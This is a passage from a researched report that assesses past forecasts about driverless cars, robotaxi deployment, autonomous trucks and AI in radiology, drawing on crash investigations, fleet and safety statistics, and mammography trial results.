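It is harder to say how much the cars depend on advice, because all seven companies that Markey's staff asked refused to disclose how often their agents step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also describes how a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. Waymo had told the senator that its software could reject bad suggestions. Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator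 to investigate the use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

One agent can serve dozens of cars only while the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but as a precaution kept from its early days, a car would sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests came in faster than the agents could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply sat in junctions and traffic lanes.

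During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, according to company data that city officials later cited (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported after a public hearing that people had to move cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Stalled cars also got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

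Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith thinks how a company handles its queue of requests may matter as much as the number of agents. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents would have had to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Smith also questions whether such cars should be called level 4, since a car that just stops in a live lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

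Waymo responded by making its cars less dependent on help. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars no longer need to consult an agent at a dark traffic signal. The change applies only to power cuts, so it did not help the cars that got stuck after the fireworks the following July.

Remote assistance probably brought driverless taxis to the public sooner. It also made the services more expensive to expand, because a larger fleet needs more agents unless each car needs help less often. Waymo told the senator that its cars' requests for help per mile had fallen considerably, but gave no figures.

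### The Uber and Cruise crashes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 350 feet away and travelling at about 45 miles per hour. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going.

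Uber had designed its software not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the human operator to intervene. When the software detected that a crash was imminent, it was too late for the gentler braking Uber allowed to prevent it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The operator was looking down towards a mobile phone, glanced up about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

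The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. But it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", because the company had done too little to assess risks or supervise its operators. Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk also contributed.

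Within days, Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplied Uber, stopped testing its own five cars even though it had developed their technology separately, according to KQED. The damage to the field doesn't seem to have lasted, since Waymo opened its public service in the same metropolitan area two and a half years later.

In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her for tens of feet. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems, including this one. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that November. By then General Motors had spent billions of dollars on the company, as Hiltzik recounts in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* General Motors shut down the robotaxi business in December 2024.

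Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city, and its closure removed one of the few serious competitors. Brooks thinks that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox now matter in the United States, and that the whole effort there would stop if both failed. But the Cruise crash can't explain any of the missed forecasts from the 2010s, because the last of them was due by the end of 2021, before the crash. Uber's crash could have contributed to the missed forecasts for 2019 and later, but not to those by Sergey Brin and Elon Musk that had already failed by the end of 2017.

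### Cost, cities and permits

Expanding a robotaxi service costs more than copying software, because someone has to build, charge, clean and repair every additional car. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo ran so few cars because they did not yet cover their costs, including the cost of developing the system. Brooks describes a running cost that is easy to overlook, which is that Waymo uses an app to pay people around $20 to deal with small problems on the spot, such as a door that a passenger left open. He expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make a profit.

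Companies also have to repeat much of the work in each city. Before Waymo opens a service, it prepares detailed maps, has professional drivers check how the system handles local streets, and sets up depots. By the end of 2025 it had trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. This work makes expansion slow at first, but later cities need not take as long. Waymo had paying passengers in six American cities in February 2026, more than five years after it opened in the first, and had cars in 15 by August.

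Permit rules held companies back in some places. California required a trained driver behind the wheel of any autonomous car on its public roads, and could not issue permits for driverless ones until April 2018. Arizona was much more relaxed, and the NTSB criticised it for lax supervision, but driverless rides didn't open to the general public there until October 2020. If regulators had been the main obstacle, driverless services should have appeared in Arizona well before that.

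### Tesla's route and Waymo's

Waymo and Tesla disagree about how to build a car that needs no driver. Waymo designed its system from the start to drive without a human, put it in cars with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and ran it in a few places before adding more. Tesla sells driver assistance to ordinary customers, relies on cameras alone, and tries to improve the system until it no longer needs a driver. It trains the system on data from its customers' cars.

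In August 2026 Waymo published ten lessons from more than 200 million driverless miles. One lesson called Tesla's approach, without naming the company, a "false summit". According to *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026), Waymo argues that a company can improve driver assistance for years and still not know how the system performs without a human driver, because neither simulated miles nor miles with a human ready to take over can replace experience with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo also argues that cameras alone are not enough, and that engineers can't build trust in a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering.

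The Uber crash supports part of this argument. When a system rarely fails, the person supervising it stops paying attention, which the NTSB called a typical effect of automation. Better driver assistance may therefore make the driver a worse backup, and a company can get stuck with a system that still needs a driver but fails too rarely to keep that driver attentive. Supervised miles are also hard to use as evidence, because when the driver takes over, engineers have to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed.

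The case for Tesla is that it could make a very large number of cars driverless without equipping a special fleet, if its software becomes reliable enough. Cameras are cheap, and customers have already paid for the cars. Karpathy thinks that Waymo got its early lead by putting many sensors on its cars, and that the industry will end up more like Tesla. Neither he nor Waymo is neutral, since he helped build Tesla's system and Waymo competes with Tesla.

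The evidence so far favors Waymo, which was carrying the public without drivers in 2020. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin only in June 2025, and Brooks doesn't count even that as a real driverless service. But it is still unclear which company's approach will reach millions of cars sooner, the question Karpathy is betting on.

### What forecasters could have known in 2016

The difficulty of proving that driverless cars are safe was public knowledge before several of the boldest forecasts. Kalra and Paddock published their figures in April 2016, and Ford, Lyft and Musk made their forecasts between August and October of that year. Kalra and Paddock also wrote that driverless cars would cause some deaths, so even a forecaster who couldn't tell which company would be affected could have expected a fatal crash to interrupt some company's plans.

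The long tail was also foreseeable, but its timing was harder to predict. Chris Urmson had already told audiences that the cars would reach some places decades before others. Karpathy knew the field well, yet he took one perfect ride as a sign that the technology was nearly ready. To forecast better, he needed to know how often the car failed and how fast that rate was falling, and a passenger can't learn either from a single trip. Brooks avoided this mistake in 2018 by separately estimating how fast research ideas appear, how fast hype grows and how fast companies deploy new technology on a large scale. He expected deployment to be slow.

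Jams like the one in San Francisco were foreseeable by the time Waymo had a large fleet. Smith and a colleague had called for emergency plans that accounted for remote agents being overwhelmed, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended planning for emergencies. Few people had reason to think about such jams in 2016, when nearly every test car had a human at the wheel.

When companies missed their dates up to 2021, it was mainly because the cars were not reliable enough. If slow diffusion had been to blame, companies would have had cars that could safely drive alone but had few buyers or no permits. Instead, Uber's car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle in 2018, and Musk's coast-to-coast drive, which needed no customers, never took place. Dmitri Dolgov, who has worked on Waymo's cars since the project began at Google, told a16z that today's AI has "nothing in common"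 with that of 2007 or 2009, and that the sensors and computers have changed just as much. Engineers had to replace most of the technology in those early cars before the public could ride without a driver.

Diffusion accounts for more of the delay after 2020, when Waymo had a service that worked in one area but still had to pay for cars, open cities one by one and collect evidence of safety. But diffusion is hard to separate from the long tail of rare situations, because a car that gets stuck less often needs fewer human agents and tow trucks, which makes it cheaper to run. Some of the cost problem is therefore due to the long tail.

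## Robotaxis and driverless trucks since 2020

By 2023 many forecasters expected little from driverless cars for years to come. The market-research firm S&P Global Mobility said that "the era of peak hype has passed" and forecast no widespread use within the next decade. California suspended Cruise's permits that autumn. Waymo gave fewer than a million rides in all of 2023, but by late 2026 it was giving about that many every two weeks.

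Robotaxis are now in service, so any prediction that they would not be deployed was wrong. But they carry only a small share of American ride-hailing passengers, so S&P's forecast, which was about adoption, may still prove right.

### Waymo's rides, cities and cars

Waymo releases its weekly totals irregularly and in round numbers, so this history combines several sources. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, gives the totals for 2023 and 2024. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 500,000 weekly rides, and Waymo (2026) gave a figure in February when it announced a $16 billion investment round. For November 2026, the number of rides comes from *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) and the number of areas from *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The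 number of cars that month comes from a recall of the whole fleet, described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date | Rides | Metropolitan areas | Cars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 1 million in the year | – | – | Contrary Research |
| 2024 | 4 million in the year | 3 | – | Contrary Research, Brooks |
| April–May 2025 | 250,000 a week | 4 | 1,500 | InsideEVs, Brooks |
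| February 2026 | Over 400,000 a week | 6 | – | Waymo |
| March 2026 | 500,000 a week | 10 | – | InsideEVs |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 a week | 15 | 4,488 | Sataua, Potter, Rivers |

Counts of the areas from the same week differ slightly. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13, while Potter gives 15. The cars are also unevenly spread across cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates that the San Francisco area had more than 1,200 cars in September, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, while Denver and San Antonio had only dozens.

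Waymo's weekly rides doubled between April 2025 and March 2026, but the official figure has hardly moved since then. FutureSearch, whose automated forecasts draw on public reports, estimates that the real number in November was between 550,000 and 700,000, because Waymo's weekly driverless mileage had grown by about half since the spring. In February, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, set out a path to the company's target of a million weekly trips in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). FutureSearch now considers it highly improbable that Waymo will reach that target.

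California's regulator publishes more exact numbers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record, and 50% more than a year earlier. But the summer was weak, and total rides in the third quarter were 3% lower than in the second.

Waymo drove 18% more miles in California that quarter but gave slightly fewer rides. Cars had no rider on board for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, moved cars around to prepare new areas, or placed them badly while its freeway service was only partly running. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Forecasters who estimate adoption from the number of cars or miles driven will currently overestimate it.

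Waymo's share of the ride-hailing market varies widely by area. It had 27% of the San Francisco market by June 2025, ahead of Lyft, according to figures from the data firm YipitData in The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). Across California, Uber and Lyft together provide roughly 25 to 27 million trips a month, according to regulator figures that Donnelly cites. If that is still about right, Waymo had between 5% and 6% of the state's trips in September 2026. Its national share is probably still under 1%, and most Americans have never been able to hail a robotaxi.

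### The safety record

Waymo also publishes a comparison between its crashes and those of human drivers. The version through June 2026 covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something, regardless of fault, that led to one of these outcomes:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
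|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require the company to file. For the human figures, Waymo's researchers used police records and mileage from the same areas. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to account for this. They didn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

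Waymo has an interest in the result, but its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and outsiders can download the data and check the calculations. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a gap too large to be luck. The figure for serious injuries is less precise because it comes from about three crashes against an expected 58. A standard 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%.

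The comparison with human drivers is hard to interpret. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would probably do better than the benchmark. Waymo acknowledges that it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with such drivers in the same way. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so data from old miles may be of little use for judging the current system. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

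The 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's test requires that there be no deaths over that distance, and Waymo's published comparison combines deaths and serious injuries in one category. The comparison is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, but much weaker evidence about deaths. It also has no human benchmark for freeways, where Waymo had its worst trouble of 2026.

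### The freeway ban

Waymo started taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it stopped freeway rides nationwide after cars drove into roadworks. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles over more than a dozen such incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It updated the software and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

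The update didn't solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but kept testing there with trained staff at the wheel, as ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported.

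The later recall documents listed eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. For now, Waymo's remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. A separate recall the same week covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

A ban can be justified even when the crash rate is low. Road workers stand a few feet from fast traffic and rely on drivers to respect the cones, so a regulator has good reason to act before somebody dies. The episode also shows that a rare problem can persist after a fix. Waymo knew about the problem with freeway roadworks in May, recalled the fleet over it in June, and had the same kind of incident in November.

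The loss of freeway service is probably slowing Waymo's growth only moderately, since the service existed in only five areas and the cars still run on city streets. During the earlier pause, rides in California fell from 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August, then recovered once freeway service resumed. The timing suggests the pause contributed to the drop, but summer demand may have been weak anyway.

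### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

Tesla remains far behind Waymo, six years after Elon Musk's deadline for a million robotaxis. It launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 by the end of the year, but in November he lowered this to a doubling, or about 60 cars. He also wanted Tesla to operate in six more cities by the end of 2025, but Brooks notes that it reached none of them. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* dates Tesla's first rides without a supervisor to 2026. By October of that year, its Houston service area covered around 250 square miles. Waymo added about that much in a single week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

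At the start of 2026, Amazon's Zoox ran small services in Las Vegas and San Francisco, giving free rides in cars without steering wheels.

Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai ran most of the commercial services in China in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. The agency's *Autonomous vehicles* also lists commercial robotaxis in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and tests in Europe, Japan and Korea. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects large fleets in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. This forecast is cautious by the standards of 2016, and one of the main reasons is the high cost of setting up in each new city.

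### Scoring Brooks

Rodney Brooks was right about the executives, but his own forecasts from January 2018 deserve the same treatment. If Waymo's service counts as driverless, they stand like this in late 2026:

| Event in the United States | No earlier than | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Wrong by about three months, if Waymo's 2020 service in the Phoenix suburbs counts |
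| Such services in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Safe: Waymo reached 10 areas in early 2026, and only with dedicated cars |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Likely to hold |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off within an area | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years |

The last forecast matters most because it describes what people now mean by a robotaxi. In his January 2025 update, Brooks conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he does not accept that the forecast failed, because by his strict definition a car that can call on remote staff isn't driverless. He also complains that, on about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, the car chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him at his door.

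Reimer also thinks the cars are less independent than they look. "It is not autonomous driving," he told Sataua, because of the people behind the scenes. In November 2025, Brooks saw an empty Waymo try three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a pallet sticking out of the back, and he blocked it by walking towards it. It finally turned round and left, and he suspects a remote human told it to.

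Brooks's 2018 forecast, however, did not mention remote help. It described a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, "even in a restricted geographical area", and his comment beside it compared this with what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already did. A passenger in San Francisco can now order such a car, and nobody in it or elsewhere is driving it. Help may also be rarer than Brooks assumes when he writes that remote staff are believed to step in every few miles. California's data for the third quarter of 2026 show 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. At most 4% of rides can have included one. The true rate of help may be higher, since staff can also respond to a request from a car while it keeps moving, but that seems even less like driving.

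Brooks's objection about pick-up points is stronger than the one about remote staff, because his original forecast specified "arbitrary" pick-up points. Still, a service that stops round the corner is much closer to an ordinary taxi than to the bus-like stops he expected to see first. Judged by the forecast's wording, the date he gave was most of a decade too late, though it is arguable whether stopping a short walk away counts as "arbitrary" pick-up.

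His forecast about 50 cities looks much stronger. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to have ten cities by the end of the year and thought a fivefold increase in 2027 unlikely. Waymo has done better than he expected. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo has 15 areas and is preparing another dozen, but that would still make only 27. A critic could reach a higher total by counting cities instead of metropolitan areas, because Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale, all near Phoenix, are each among the country's 100 biggest cities. Brooks counts each metropolitan area once, so he and a critic could disagree about this forecast too.

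Brooks predicted that a good service in one city would come later than it did, but so far he has been roughly right about how slowly it would spread to other cities.

### What yearly doubling implies

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, what percentage of American ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles at level 4 or above in 2027 and 2030. The figure was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The superforecaster Dan Mayland predicted 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, and he explains these forecasts in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

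Mayland assumed that the share would roughly double every year. After *n* years of doubling, it is

0.27% × 2ⁿ

Three doublings would raise the starting share 8-fold to 2.16%, and six would raise it 64-fold to 17.3%. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, about 27 times the starting share, equivalent to tripling every year for three years.

| End of year | Doubling | Doubling, but flat in 2026 | Tripling |
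|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2025 | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.81% |
| 2026 | 1.1% | 0.54% | 2.4% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| 2030 | 17.3% | 8.6% | Over 100% |

One flat year, whenever it comes, removes one doubling and so halves every later figure, including the one for 2030. Mayland saw this risk and named a likely cause, an accident followed by a regulatory backlash. The freeway ban is a mild version of that, without the accident. He also thought his forecast could be too low, mainly if Musk suddenly turned a large number of existing Teslas into robotaxis.

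A rough estimate for late 2026 can show which column fits best. According to Sacra, Waymo was giving about 200,000 rides a week in early 2025, just after the starting quarter. If the market has stayed the same size, 500,000 rides a week would be 0.68% of it, and 700,000, the top of FutureSearch's range, would be 0.95%. Both shares are below the 1.1% that doubling requires but above the share for a flat year. Other companies add little to these shares.

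Mayland's 2.2% would require about 1.6 million rides a week in 2027, and the experts' median of 7.3% would require about 5.4 million. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars worldwide by the end of 2027. If they were all in the United States and each gave as many rides as Waymo's cars do now, they would provide between 2.2 and 3.1 million rides a week, or 3% to 4% of the market. Mayland's number is therefore achievable if Waymo meets its ambitious plan on time, but even then the total would fall short of the experts' median unless Tesla or another company grows enormously.

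Mayland suspected that the experts had judged progress on the road by the fast progress in AI. He thought regulators and the physical work of starting service in each city would hold robotaxis back however good the software became. Events since his forecast support that view, although his own number now looks a little high.

Forecasts from banks vary even more widely. Goldman Sachs expected about 35,000 American robotaxis in 2030, with 8% of the ride-hailing market. That is close to the number the fleet would reach if it doubled every year except one, with no growth in the other. Another Goldman Sachs forecast put the global fleet of ride-hailing robotaxis at a few million in 2030. Both forecasts can be right only if nearly all of those robotaxis are outside the United States.

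### Trucks and drivers' jobs

Some of the starkest forecasts about driverless vehicles were about truck drivers. In December 2016 the White House estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs, many of them in trucking, but gave no date. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, warned that by 2030 driverless trucks could eliminate up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million driving jobs in the United States and Europe. People who repeated this figure often left out that it was the upper end of a set of scenarios.

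Motorways seemed suited to driverless trucks because they have no pedestrians, traffic lights or left turns across traffic. In October 2016 a truck from Otto, a start-up that Uber had just bought, carried beer for 120 miles down a Colorado highway while its driver sat in the sleeping compartment. But a loaded truck at motorway speed needs more than 500 feet to stop, so its sensors have to recognise hazards from very far away. It also can't just stop in its lane when the situation is unclear, as a robotaxi on a quiet street can. Waymo's trouble with roadworks suggests that motorways are harder than they look, even for driverless cars.

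Many of the companies gave up on driverless trucks. Uber closed its truck programme in 2018. Starsky Robotics sent a truck with nobody in it down a Florida highway in 2019 and shut down the next year. Embark, which was worth billions when it went public in 2021, sold itself for about $71 million in 2023. Waymo stopped developing trucks the same year to concentrate on taxis.

Aurora, which had taken over Uber's self-driving unit, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though the software still did the driving. Goldman Sachs counted a handful of driverless trucks in commercial fleets in 2025 and forecast about 25,000 for 2030.

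The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2016 and just over 2 million in 2024. The increase reflects demand for freight and isn't evidence for or against automation, because there are too few driverless trucks to affect a workforce of that size. If the 25,000 driverless trucks in Goldman's forecast arrive on time, and each does the work of three drivers because it can run day and night, they would replace about 75,000 people, or less than 4% of the total. The International Transport Forum's upper scenario for 2030 would require a change many times larger.

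Robotaxis may already be taking some work from human drivers. Gridwise Analytics, which tracks the earnings of ride-hailing drivers, compared the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter a year earlier. Quartz reports that drivers in five metropolitan areas with robotaxis completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour, compared with 2.6% fewer nationwide. The share of time online that drivers spent carrying passengers fell by similar amounts, 2.5% in those areas and 2.1% nationwide. This comparison is weak evidence of an effect, because the five areas may differ from the rest of the country in other ways, such as how many new drivers signed up.

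## Radiology: the 2016 forecast that AI would outdo radiologists within five years

In 2016, the year Ford and Lyft named 2021 as the date for driverless cars, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years. Hinton had helped to develop deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which had recently made computers good at recognising pictures. *Is the singularity near* quotes his remarks at a machine-learning conference in Toronto, where he compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because the outcome was "completely obvious." He added that it might take ten years, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

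The economist Joshua Gans was there and recalls that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction from his recommendation, and the two should be judged separately. Hinton predicted that software would read medical images better than radiologists by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest, and said people should stop training new radiologists. The recommendation follows from the prediction only if hospitals would let the software work alone and radiologists did little besides read images.

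### How well AI reads images

Hinton didn't say which images he meant or how to measure "better". On the most generous reading, he was right within about a year. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. According to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, it could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists and classify a scan in under a second. But pneumonia on a chest X-ray is only one of the hundreds of findings radiologists look for across different types of images.

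Models of this kind also tend to do worse on scans from hospitals outside their training data. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points. Hospitals use different scanners and record their data in different ways. Developers usually leave blurred or ambiguous images out of the training set, so a model learns mostly from cases that doctors already find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Developers often don't test for such problems. Of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital.

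A tool that works well by itself may not help the doctor who uses it. In the 1990s companies developed software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and it did well in trials. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. From 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics found that the seven clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using the software caught barely half of the cancers, while a second group caught 68% on the same films without it. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without marks was clean. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

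Adoption therefore did not prove benefit, and AI for mammograms needed a trial with real patients, which Sweden's MASAI trial provided. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women in the national screening programme to one of two groups, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

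The final results came out in early 2026. The figures below come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) and an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers (diagnosed between screenings), per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
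| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | 44% less | – |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was larger in the full trial.

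Interval cancers matter most here because they include the ones that screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, and AusDoc credited AI with the cut in its headline, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers showed that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse than reading by two radiologists, which was their aim, but they didn't show that it prevents interval cancers.

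The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but should also be read with caution. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If some of those would never have caused harm, the figure overstates the AI's benefit. The expert panel thinks this is unlikely to explain the result, because most of the extra cancers were invasive, though small and not yet in the lymph nodes.

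The MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI can take the place of a second reader. Its main limitation as a test of Hinton's prediction is that a radiologist looked at every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not test AI alone.

A Norwegian study came closer to that. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes how researchers ran a commercial AI model on 30,724 existing three-dimensional mammograms. If radiologists had read only the ones the AI rated high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The programme normally has two radiologists read each scan, so a cut of more than half means many scans would have reached no radiologist. The researchers calculated these figures from past scans, and the AI did not affect any woman's care.

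### What the systems of 2026 can do

Regulators have started to clear broader tools. In September 2026 the FDA cleared software that looks for several kinds of abnormality on a chest X-ray, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) calls it one of the first such products built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks.

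The strongest systems draft the whole report for a radiologist to correct. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed accuracy never seen before* (2025) describes one, in use at the university's own hospitals, whose drafts are "95 percent complete". Across 23,960 X-rays, half of them read with the system, radiologists averaged 159.8 seconds per X-ray with a draft and 189.2 without, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency*. That is a saving of 15.5%, much less than the Northwestern page's heading "It doubled our efficiency" implies. The radiologist Nina Kottler, drawing on eight million reports, later put the efficiency gain from AI drafts at 20% for CT scans and about 31% for X-rays (summarized in Hall (2026), *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*).

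AI drafts may also improve accuracy. In November 2026 the company Aidoc released a preliminary study of its First Read system, covering more than 20,000 cases. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that specialists who did not know which reports had started as AI drafts found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of the CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%. Aidoc has an obvious interest in the result, and the product is still investigational. In June the FDA had given its "breakthrough" designation to two systems that draft chest X-ray reports (Palmer, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, 2026). The designation gets a company closer attention from the agency during review but does not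 permit it to sell the product.

Europe may have gone further. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara won certification in 32 countries in September 2026 for software that reports normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. That would put into use roughly what Hinton had in mind, but only for one type of scan and only when the result is normal.

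The five-year version of the prediction was wrong. In 2021, AI beat radiologists in tests on particular findings, but it came nowhere near doing so across the full range of what they read. The ten-year version is harder to judge. It looks close to right for screening mammograms. For the rest of the field, most of the evidence from 2026 compares radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't, which doesn't show whether AI alone would do better than either group.

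### What happened to the profession

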